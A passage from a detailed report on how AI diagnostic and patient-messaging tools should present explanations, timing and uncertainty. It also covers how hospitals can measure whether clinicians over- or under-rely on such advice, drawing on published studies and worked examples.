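| One action | "Your potassium is too high. Call the surgery today and book another blood test within three days." | People with several suggestions often lose the right one |
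| When to get urgent help | "Call 999 if you faint, have chest pain or feel your heart beating unevenly." | People tend to underestimate urgency |
| What would change the advice | "You may need the test sooner if you have kidney disease, feel unwell or take potassium tablets. Tell us when you call." | Patients leave out facts when they don't know which ones matter |
| What the software used | "Our records show that you take ramipril. Tell us if this is wrong or if you take anything else." | The patient knows his medicines better than the software does |
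| Questions for the doctor | "Should I keep taking ramipril until the test? Could something have gone wrong with the first sample?" | A possible cause can look like a conclusion |

The new version contains almost no argument. The first comment presented two real possible causes in a way that encouraged the man to stop worrying. The new version presents them as questions that somebody still has to answer. Xu, quoted by Columbia DBMI, similarly wants software to help patients arrive at an appointment ready to say what they noticed, what is still uncertain and what they want to ask, instead of arriving with a diagnosis they already believe.

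The action is also fairly safe if the software is wrong. A second test takes the man an hour if the first sample was faulty, and lets his doctor find out within days if his potassium really is high. Telling someone that a mole is harmless carries more risk, because they are likely to do nothing. An app that judges photographs could reduce that risk by adding, "If this mole has changed or bled, show it to a doctor, whatever the result here."

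Some actions have no such safe default. If the software tells the man to stop taking ramipril, he cannot check whether the advice is right, and following it may harm him if it is wrong. Such advice should go to a clinician first.

A letter refusing a loan can follow much the same plan, starting with what the applicant should do, and by when, if the lender has used wrong information.

### Checking that readers have understood

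Asking patients to say in their own words what they will do is a better check of whether they understood a message than asking them whether it is clear. Palod and colleagues' participants were poor judges of how much an explanation had helped them.

For the blood test, the software could hide the message and ask the man, "When will you call the surgery?" and "What would make you call 999?" If he answers "next week" to the first question, the software can show him again what to do. If he still gets it wrong, a nurse should telephone him. The two questions take less than a minute and check whether he understood the parts of the message that could affect his safety.

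The maker should also test the message on people before releasing it, including older people and those who left school early. Simulated patients are a poor substitute. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients, who named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the people did. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario did not predict how well people did in the same scenario.

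Testing a message on a handful of readers is not enough. If one reader in 20 misunderstands it, a group of ten has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of including no such reader. With 60 readers, the chance falls to about 5%. Even a one-in-20 rate of misunderstanding would affect many patients if the software sends thousands of messages a month.

Some of the test messages should contain mistakes that patients could reasonably catch, such as a medicine they have never taken. If most testers overlook a wrong medicine, the message needs to make the medicine list more prominent or ask patients to confirm it. Testers can't be expected to notice that a potassium result belongs to somebody else, so the surgery has to catch that error before it sends the message.

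## Deciding when the reader sees the explanation and how doubt is shown

After settling the wording of an explanation, its designer still has to choose when it appears, whether the reader has to ask for it, whether to give a verdict or the evidence on both sides, and how to show doubt.

Suppose the emergency doctor opens the notes of the man with chest pain and the software's diagnosis, "pneumonia", is already on the screen. She will probably examine him with pneumonia in mind and see each finding that fits as confirmation. This influence of the first answer a person sees is called anchoring. If she has to enter her own diagnosis first, his swollen calf may lead her to write "blood clot?". The software's answer then differs from hers, which gives her a reason to look again.

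### Asking for a first judgement

Requiring a first judgement is a kind of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick, habitual decision and makes a person think it through. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), cognitive forcing began in fields like medicine and aviation, as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and rules that require naming an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

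Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general opinion of the AI's competence, and that simply being given explanations can raise that opinion. In their experiment, 199 American adults looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. Others had to choose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, had to click to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

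| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With forcing, participants gave more than three times as many right answers on meals that the AI got wrong, but people without any AI still did far better on them. The total hardly changed, so forcing must have reduced right answers on the meals the AI got right. Based on the averages, participants were right on about 72% of those meals without forcing and 67% with it. At those rates, forcing produces more right answers overall only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. This estimate is rough because the averages are rounded and the difference in the total was not significant. Still, when a tool is very accurate, forcing can prevent few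 errors and may get in the way of many good suggestions.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that making a first judgement works better than pressing a button or waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. This held when a right answer had to include both the ingredient and its best replacement. When finding the ingredient was enough, people who don't enjoy demanding thought gained about as much as those who do.

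#### What happened with clinicians

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians answered each question alone before they saw the model's answer. They adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when only the model was right, and kept their own 64.6% of the time (95% interval 51.0% to 78.4%) when only they were right. They gave up more than a third of those right answers. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment had also made a first judgement before wrong advice changed their minds. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, and wrong advice might have changed more minds in such a group.

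*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that used AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on skin disease, final accuracy also differed little between the two orders.

In a smaller study, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists diagnosed cases alone and then reviewed an AI's suggestions. All five improved overall, though they sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. In one comparison, their unaided accuracy varied widely, but their accuracy with the AI ranged only from 46.67% to 50.00%, so the AI probably shaped their final answers more than their first judgements did.

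The quality of a first judgement also depends on the skill of the person making it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested AI advice with 228 physicians on difficult sepsis cases, a type on which the AI was known to perform less well. The three forms of advice were designed to leave physicians room for their own reasoning. Without advice, physicians chose an optimal treatment in only 47.1% of decisions. In cases this hard, a physician who disagrees with the AI has little reason to assume that the AI is wrong.

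*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk. The case for requiring a first judgement in clinical settings is therefore plausible but weak.

Having clinicians decide before they see the model's advice also leaves a record of their initial decision. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians who saw the same patients then compared the plans without knowing which version had the model's help. A clinic that keeps both versions can see which decisions the advice changed and whether it improved them.

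### Why chat rarely led to joint reasoning

In a chat tool, clinicians get an answer only when they ask. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 American clinicians use one on two difficult cases, both transplant patients with severe infections. In later sessions, clinicians also commented on 14 mock-up screens that presented a recommendation in different ways. The researchers asked about voice tools in interviews but did not test them.

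In 86% of the encounters, clinicians used the chat to look up facts such as doses or drug interactions. In 70%, they scanned the answer for a drug name or number instead of reading it all. One clinician had already decided on an antibiotic plan, so he asked only about dosing and stopped reading when he reached the dosing table. There were 12 clinicians with two cases each, so these percentages are based on at most 24 encounters.

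The clinicians knew the model could do more, but many had made up their minds before asking, and their narrow questions didn't prompt it to challenge them. Some kept their questions narrow to stay in control. One said, "I don't want it driving the reasoning unless I ask for it." The format also contributed, because a long answer has to be read in order, while a clinician choosing between three antibiotics wants to compare them while keeping the notes and blood results in view.

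Five clinicians engaged more than the earlier ones when the researchers had them first write a note to a specialist, summarising the case and their question, and use it as the prompt. They checked whether the model had identified the main problem and criticised its advice. One objected that the advice should have started with giving the patient oxygen. Writing the note is much like making a first judgement, since the clinician has to decide what matters before reading the model's answer. But these were different clinicians from the earlier ones, they were following instructions, and the researchers didn't measure whether their decisions were better.

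On the mock-up screens, clinicians preferred tables, cards and diagrams that showed every factor at once. They disliked zooming in or opening panels because they could no longer see the whole case. This supports putting only the long reasoning behind a click.

Voice seemed useful for taking notes but poor for advice, because clinicians can't skim a spoken answer or easily look at a blood result while listening to one. One participant reported that some patients objected to being recorded, and that a transcription tool had attributed the doctor's words to the patient. These are opinions about voice tools and mock-ups, and clinicians might behave differently with working versions.

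### A verdict or the evidence on both sides

A two-sided explanation gives the case for and against an answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using different language models to argue for different views, while a person makes the decision.

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments, but these arguments were no better than a full chain of thought at helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, by 20.8 percentage points with two-sided arguments, 21.0 with the chain of thought and 6.2 with no explanation.

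A language model can also write a fluent case against anything, including a correct diagnosis. Two paragraphs of equal length make the evidence look evenly balanced even when it isn't. For the man with chest pain, a table of findings would be safer than two essays:

| Finding | Pneumonia | Blood clot in the lung |
|---|---|---|
| Mild fever | Fits | Fits |
| Raised white cell count | Fits | Fits |
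| Shadow at the base of the lung | Fits | Fits |
| Pain on breathing in | Fits | Fits |
| Swollen calf | Does not explain it | Fits |
| Scan of the lung arteries | Not done | Not done |

The doctor can see in seconds that the four findings listed as support for pneumonia don't distinguish it from a clot. This speed matters because research with 731 people, cited in *AI Watchdog*, found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. Clinicians would have to approve the entries beforehand, and the layout still needs to be tested with wrong advice.

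### Where a confidence figure comes from

Software can also show doubt with a number, but "90% confident" can mean several things:

- **A predictive model's probability.** A program trained to classify X-rays calculates it from the image.
- **Agreement between repeated answers.** The software asks a language model the same question ten times, and nine answers are "pneumonia". This measures consistency, so a model that always makes the same mistake would score 100%.
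- **The probability of the words.** A language model calculates how likely each next word is. "Pneumonia" and "chest infection" may split the probability between them, although they mean nearly the same thing here.
- **Stated confidence.** The designer asks the language model to write down how sure it is. It produces the number by next-word prediction, like the rest of its text, so the number may reflect how people usually write about such cases. Training that favours helpful, assured answers may push it up further.

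None of these is a measured success rate. To check whether a figure is calibrated, the hospital has to collect cases with the same label and count how many diagnoses were right. Suppose it checks 100 cases labelled "90% confident" and finds 75 correct. That is 25 errors, when doctors would have expected 10. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 66% to 82%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

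The simplest correction is to change the label to 75%. But the 100 cases might look like this:

| Cases labelled "90% confident" | Number | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough and fever | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Chest pain | 40 | 21 | 53% |
| All | 100 | 75 | 75% |

The new label would then be too low for coughs and far too high for chest pain. The hospital should check the main complaints separately and use more cases, since the interval for 21 out of 40 runs from 37% to 67%. Good calibration is also not enough, because a tool that labels every case "75%" and is right three times in four is perfectly calibrated, but its label doesn't help the doctor find the errors.

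### Ways to express doubt

| Form | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "75% likely to be pneumonia" | Looks exact, and doesn't show which patients the figure is based on |
| Frequency | "Of 100 past patients given this suggestion, 75 had pneumonia" | Misleads if this patient is unlike the others |
| Words | "Possibly pneumonia" | One reader may take it to mean 20% and another 60% |
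| Missing data | "No scan of the lung arteries" | A long list can bury the gap that matters |
| Refusal to advise | "This software cannot assess chest pain with a swollen leg. Ask a senior doctor." | Withdraws help, perhaps when the reader needs it most |

The clinicians in Rahdari and colleagues' study disliked both percentages and hedged wording. One said that 63% confidence "doesn't map to any decision I actually make", and others wanted a plain yes or no. Yet their favourite screens included one with numerical match scores, such as 99 for a particular antibiotic. That preference is worrying because these scores have no fixed meaning, and a hurried reader could easily take 99 for 99% certainty.

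Showing the AI's confidence may not change what people do. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Probabilities did affect the medical students in Khanna and colleagues' study. Among students given no written reason, those who saw probabilities instead of a single diagnosis put 7.8 points more on the right diagnosis when the AI was wrong, but 3.3 points fewer when it was right. Because the AI was wrong 27% of the time, the two effects almost cancel out.

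A statement of doubt is more useful when it comes with an action to take. An example is "One in four of these suggestions is wrong. Check for a clot before treating this as pneumonia." This addresses the complaint that a percentage doesn't lead to a decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that language models could put signals of uncertainty into words. If they do, the frequency should come from the hospital's count, and the model should only phrase it.

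It makes sense for a tool to give no advice when essential information is missing or when readers do better without the tool. The difficulty of a case is not enough reason alone. Physicians in the sepsis experiment were right less than half the time on their own, so even imperfect advice might have helped them.

### An assistant that interrupts for serious concerns

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried both advice on request and advice that interrupts. Its first language-model assistant gave advice only when the clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback.

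*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that replaced it in January 2025. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, GPT-4o checks the notes in the background and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open. Red is a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can keep her decision. She has therefore always made a first judgement before seeing the response, and this takes no extra time because she has to write the notes anyway.

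Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often told the patient what would happen next and found it awkward to change the plan.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had it then rated 5,666 of nearly 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote it.

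#### What the explanations contributed

These results can't show whether the written reasons helped. Every clinician with the tool received the colour, the reason and the suggested action together, and the comparison group received none of them. To measure the effect of the reasons, Penda would have to give some clinicians the same alerts and suggested actions without them.

The effect also depended on management. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as for clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, adjusted the thresholds, appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of these visits fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be chance, and 12.7%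 afterwards.

A later randomised trial of nearly the same tool, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, found less benefit for patients. It followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the interval includes 1, so the trial shows no clear effect either way. However, experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool.

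Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician who said that without the tool she would have sent home a child whose condition a specialist later confirmed.

#### The colours as a measure of doubt

Korom and colleagues also compared the last colour the software assigned with the physicians' ratings. The table shows how often the physicians found a clinically meaningful error.

| Last colour | Diagnosis | Treatment | Choice of tests |
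|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours were informative for diagnosis and treatment, but not for the choice of tests. One in five diagnoses and one in three treatment plans with a green tick still had an error. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the exact rates are uncertain. Even so, the label "no serious concern found" would describe green more accurately than a tick.

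### When friction is worth its cost

A busy clinician may resent any extra step or click through it without thinking. Penda's experience supports this objection. Its staff had to acknowledge every red alert, but at first they mostly carried on as before. In the later trial, which added no new incentives, experts judged 91.8% of the advice behind 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

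The red alerts were also more common than the design suggests. At the start of Penda's study, about 45% of visits with clinicians who had the tool triggered at least one. The share fell to 35% as these clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes.

Pressure can lead people to wrongly accept or wrongly reject software's advice, either of which is quicker than checking it. The FDA warns that people short of time follow software too readily, while *SimClinician* (2025) cites evidence that physicians under mental strain reject its advice more often.

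But friction need not add much time. A 30-second wait for each of 30 patients would add 15 minutes to a shift, while asking the doctor for a diagnosis before showing the software's diagnosis adds almost no time if the doctor has to record one anyway. Consultations in the Kenyan trial lasted a median of 11 minutes with or without the tool. A clinic should track how often people override each kind of alert and remove the kinds that are usually wrong or never change a decision.

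| Choice | Justified when | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement, then advice | The reader can form a view, and wrong advice is fairly common or very harmful | The reader has no basis for a view, or seconds matter |
| Advice first | The response is safe even after a false alarm, such as examining the patient | It could start a risky treatment |
| Explanation on request | It contains long reasoning or full sources | It contains a warning the reader must not miss |
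| Interruption | The danger is serious, the alert is usually right, and there is still time to change the plan | Most alerts change nothing |
| Evidence on both sides | A clinician can weigh it, and it shows which findings distinguish the options | A patient would have to judge a medical argument |
| Confidence as a frequency | The maker has checked enough similar cases | The number is only the language model's own statement |
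| Refusal to advise | Essential data are missing, or readers do better without the tool | The case is merely difficult |

Patients seldom have a diagnosis to commit to, but they can report what they have noticed. An app that judges photographs of moles could ask whether the mole has grown or bled before it shows a result. Someone who has just read "harmless" may be less likely to remember that the mole bled.

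## Measuring whether trust matches reliability

Even if a hospital carefully chooses the wording, timing and signs of doubt in its explanations, they can make wrong advice more convincing. To find out whether this happens, the hospital has to give readers both right and wrong advice on cases with known answers and record what they do.

### A test that a hospital could run

Suppose a hospital wants to test the written explanations of a tool that diagnoses chest pain. The hospital needs emergency doctors, past cases and two versions of the screen. Both versions show the same diagnosis, but only one adds the explanation.

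1. **Collect representative cases with known answers.** The hospital draws them from its own records, including the muddled ones, and specialists who haven't seen the tool's output confirm each diagnosis.
2. **Include enough wrong advice.** The hospital runs the current version of the tool on all the cases. It keeps every case that the tool gets wrong and a random sample of the rest, so that the advice is wrong in perhaps a third of the test.
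3. **Ask for a first judgement.** Each doctor reads a case without advice and records a diagnosis, the next step in care and her confidence.
4. **Show the advice.** Chance decides whether she sees the diagnosis alone or with the explanation.
5. **Ask for a final judgement.** She answers the same questions again, and learns how she did only after the last case.

Using the tool's real errors takes more work than inventing some, but invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded studies with a simulated AI for a similar reason, since real models and explanation methods have limits that the design must take into account. It also excluded 18 papers whose participants had no knowledge relevant to the task. A hospital should likewise test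 emergency software on emergency doctors rather than students, who might respond differently.

The first judgement shows what the doctor would have done without help. It also lets researchers calculate the best result anyone could get by combining the information in that judgement and the AI's advice, and measure how far people fall short of it (*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, 2024).

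But asking for a first judgement also changes the task, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues acknowledge in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Someone who has already committed to an answer may stick to it. If the finished tool will show its advice immediately, the hospital should add a group of doctors who see the advice from the start and compare their final accuracy with that of the doctors who judge first. Doctors may also change their minds just because they look at a case twice. Having them review a few cases a second time without advice would show how often that happens.

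### Why ratings cannot replace the test

Asking the doctors whether they trust the tool and find its explanations helpful would take much less work. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, show what such a questionnaire can miss. They gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short written cases each, with recommendations from a language model. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it.

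On a seven-point scale, the average of the three ratings was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones. But participants still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (half) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16%). These counts treat 50 missing answers as rejections. Without them, the figures are 52% and 13%. A hospital that looked only at the ratings might miss these errors and conclude that its staff could tell good advice from bad.

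Participants did not make a judgement before seeing each recommendation, so it is unknown how many of the 374 mistakes they would have made anyway. The wrong recommendations also appeared only in particular cases at particular points in the sequence, which may explain part of the difference in trust. Even so, lower trust did not guarantee that people would reject bad advice.

People's reports of their own reliance are also only loosely related to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often participants followed the AI's recommendation, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Participants who reported relying on the AI more also used its explanations more often, but those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less.

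A trust rating can predict how people use an AI's advice without showing whether they use it well. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more corrected more of their own mistakes when it was right, but also gave up more of their right answers when it was wrong. Adding explanations changed how often people corrected their mistakes but left average trust almost the same, at 4.40 out of 7 compared with 4.45, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the effect.

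Most research on trust still relies on self-reports. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Forty-one of these used participants' own ratings, 17 looked at behaviour, and only six measured whether trust matched the AI's competence. The oncology trial of atomic fact-checking found a large rise in trust, but it didn't measure this match either. Ratings can't show whether staff use a tool well, but they are still worth collecting because they can show why staff avoid it.

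### Two rates that belong together

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures based on the first and final judgements.

**Correction rate** = initially wrong answers that end up right after right advice ÷ all initially wrong answers followed by right advice

**Keeping rate** = initially right answers that stay right after wrong advice ÷ all initially right answers followed by wrong advice

The correction rate is called relative AI reliance, and a low rate means underreliance. The keeping rate is called relative self-reliance, and a low rate means overreliance. A perfect reader would score 100% on both.

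Suppose 40 doctors take the chest-pain test and each judges 30 cases, half with the diagnosis alone and half with an explanation as well, giving 600 judgements for each version of the screen. The counts in this table are invented, and the first judgements are the same in both versions to keep the arithmetic simple.

| First judgement | Tool's advice | Judgements per version | Right at the end, diagnosis alone | Right at the end, with explanation |
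|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 160 | 80 | 112 |
| Right | Wrong | 100 | 70 | 55 |
| Right | Right | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 600 | 390 | 407 |

The explanation raises the correction rate from 50% (80 of 160) to 70% (112 of 160) but lowers the keeping rate from 70% to 55%. Final accuracy rises from 65% to 68%, so a hospital that looked only at that figure would see a small improvement and miss the 15 additional correct diagnoses that doctors gave up.

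Without the first judgements, the hospital could also overestimate how often the tool misled doctors. With the explanation, doctors' final judgements were wrong in 145 of the 200 cases with wrong advice. But they had been wrong in 100 of those cases before they saw any advice, so the tool misled them in 45.

The rates exclude cases in which the doctor's first judgement and the advice agree, because nobody can tell which one the doctor followed. They also exclude cases in which both are wrong. When doctors type a diagnosis instead of choosing between two options, the hospital should separately count how many replace their own wrong diagnosis with the tool's wrong diagnosis. Changing a diagnosis from a heart attack to a pulled muscle is dangerous even when both are wrong.

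#### Adjusting for how often the tool errs

The tool was wrong in a third of the test cases because the hospital wanted to see how doctors handle errors. Suppose it is wrong in only a tenth of ordinary cases. The hospital then has to give the cases with right advice nine-tenths of the weight:

- Doctors alone: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%
- Doctors with the diagnosis: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 35% = 75.5%
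- Doctors with the diagnosis and explanation: 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 27.5% = about 82%

The explanation's advantage has grown from about 3 points to 6.5. But the tool alone would be right 90% of the time, so even doctors who see the explanation would do worse than the software they are supposed to check. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if people with AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone. Doctors who see the explanation don't meet that standard, although they do better than doctors in the other two arrangements.

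That standard may be too strict for a hospital that needs a doctor to take responsibility, and overall accuracy ignores how serious each mistake is. The standard still shows the hospital that most of its remaining losses come from doctors who reject good advice.

### What experiments with these measures have found

Schemmer and colleagues measured the two rates in 199 people who had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. A classifier gave each person advice on 16 reviews, and half of that advice was wrong by design. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the classifier had a correction rate of 38.9%, compared with 29.6% for those who saw only the advice. Their keeping rate was 69.5%, compared with 71.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

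The researchers conclude that the explanations reduced underreliance and that people weren't simply following the advice more often. The first conclusion is reasonable, although the result was only just significant. The second is less certain because each keeping rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a drop of about 11 points to a rise of about 6.

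*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced a higher correction rate than explanations based on features of the case, but a lower keeping rate than no explanation. Both estimates were very imprecise. The keeping rate, for instance, was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower. Reporting only one of the two rates would make the examples look clearly good or clearly bad.

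*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested ordinary-language explanations of AI advice. The explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 points when the AI gave a single recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

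#### A measure called false trust

Palod and colleagues use a different measure in their experiment with exam problems. False trust is the share of the answers a person accepts that turn out to be wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

In their paper, false trust was highest with the bare answer (47.3%), followed by the one-sided explanation (43.9%), the summary (43.6%), the full chain of thought (41.9%) and the two-sided explanation (40.9%). These figures contradict the paper's statement that one-sided explanations and chains of thought significantly increased false trust compared with a bare answer. The main text reports no significance tests for these differences. A footnote attributes the high figure for the bare answer to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other groups had the same limits.

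The measure also depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If the AI were right 95% of the time instead of half the time, and people's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same, false trust with the one-sided explanation would fall from 43.9% to about 4%, although readers would be no better at spotting errors. A hospital can use false trust to describe what happens on its own wards, but the figure isn't comparable with one from a hospital whose tool has a different error rate.

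#### The average across studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles. On average, people did better with AI advice and explanations than without any support (4,589 participants). The gain from explanations over AI advice alone was small (7,706 participants).

Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the average gain, already small, may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself. Haag looked at attribution scores, similar examples and descriptions of what would change the result. The results may not carry over to a language model's written argument, which is a different kind of explanation, but they still suggest that a hospital should plan its test to detect a small effect.

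### When a persuasive explanation is worth having

As with the medical students, a persuasive explanation can raise average accuracy if the advice is right often enough. We can work out how often using the averages from the mole experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which lay people judged photographs with a classifier's help. Xu and colleagues did not do the calculation below themselves.

With a written explanation, participants gained 13.4 points when the classifier was right and lost 21.1 when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of photographs that the classifier gets right, the average change in accuracy is:

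13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*)

The average gain is zero when the classifier's accuracy, *p*, is 21.1 ÷ 34.5, or about 61%. A less accurate classifier would leave people worse off than if they had judged the photographs alone. At the study's accuracy of 83.3%, the average gain is 7.7 points.

A designer who has already decided to show the verdict needs to know whether adding text helps. The verdict alone brought a gain of 8.6 points when the classifier was right and a loss of 14.6 when it was wrong. Adding text increases the gain by 4.8 points and the loss by 6.5. These effects balance when *p* is 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 57.5%, and adding text is better above that.

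If mistakes after wrong advice do more harm than other mistakes, the classifier must be more accurate for text to be worth adding. The last column shows how many times as heavily the hospital would have to count that harm before adding text was no better than showing the verdict alone.

| Classifier right | Change with text, compared with no AI | Text compared with the verdict alone | Weight on harm that cancels the advantage |
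|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.9 points | −0.9 points | None: text is already worse |
| 75% | +4.8 points | +2.0 points | 2.2 |
| 83.3% | +7.7 points | +2.9 points | 3.7 |
| 95% | +11.7 points | +4.2 points | 14 |

A weight of 3.7 is not extreme, since many people would consider a missed melanoma far more than 3.7 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment. But a wrong verdict can cause either one, so a developer should weight the two mistakes separately.

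The table assumes that both effects stay fixed as accuracy changes. This is probably untrue, because people may follow a more accurate tool more readily and find its remaining mistakes harder to spot.

The figures are also uncertain. If the extra gain is held at 4.8 points and the extra harm varies across its 95% interval (0.3 to 9.3 points), the cancelling weight at 83.3% accuracy ranges from 2.6 to 80. A developer can use the same method but needs its own measurements.

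### How many cases and readers

Tests need to be large because the keeping rate, the most important number, uses only a small part of the data: judgements that were right before the doctor saw wrong advice. The invented test had 100 of these for each version of the screen, so the 95% interval for the measured fall from 70% to 55% is about 2 to 28 percentage points. Judgements by the same doctor resemble each other, and an interval that accounted for this would be wider.

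Suppose the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the keeping rate from 70% to 60%. A standard formula gives the number of relevant judgements for each version:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 350

If doctors start with the right diagnosis in half of the cases with wrong advice, the hospital needs about 700 judgements on such cases to get 350 useful ones. If a third of the test cases have wrong advice, that requires 2,100 judgements per version, or 140 doctors with 15 cases each. The hospital would need 14,000 judgements per version if it drew its cases at random and the tool was wrong once in 20, which is the main reason to include extra wrong advice.

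The test also needs many different errors. Seven hundred judgements of the same five mistakes would show precisely how doctors respond to those five, but little about how they respond to others. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with radiologists had this weakness.

If the tool makes no dangerous mistakes in 300 cases, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of cases. A hospital shouldn't wait for these rare mistakes to appear by chance. It can search its records for patients with a clot, a torn aorta or another condition that doctors must not miss, and test those cases as a separate set. The results would show how doctors respond to the tool's mistakes, but not how often it makes them.

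A single hospital will rarely have 140 emergency doctors available for a test. Several hospitals could share one test, or the developer could run it and publish the counts for both rates. A smaller test can still reveal a very large problem, but finding no statistically significant harm would not prove safety.

### Results by expertise and patient group

An average can combine readers who benefit from an explanation with readers who are misled by it. The hospital should therefore report both rates separately for junior and senior staff, and for nurses and doctors if both will use the tool.

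Choudhury and colleagues found that the gap in trust between right and wrong advice was larger among participants with more than ten years of experience and smaller on harder cases. They describe these results as suggestions for further research because the sample was small. It included only nine physicians, too few to show how physicians and nurses differ.

A reader's ability to check an answer also varies from case to case. Palod and colleagues asked participants how well they knew each problem. When participants thought they might solve it with more time, they judged the AI's answer correctly 47.4% of the time without an explanation and 61.0% with the one-sided explanation. When they had no idea how to solve it, the figures were 46.7% and 51.2%. The explanation may have helped most when readers already had some idea how to solve the problem, though the groups are small and participants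 rated their own knowledge. A hospital can collect the same information by asking doctors how confident they are in their first judgement.

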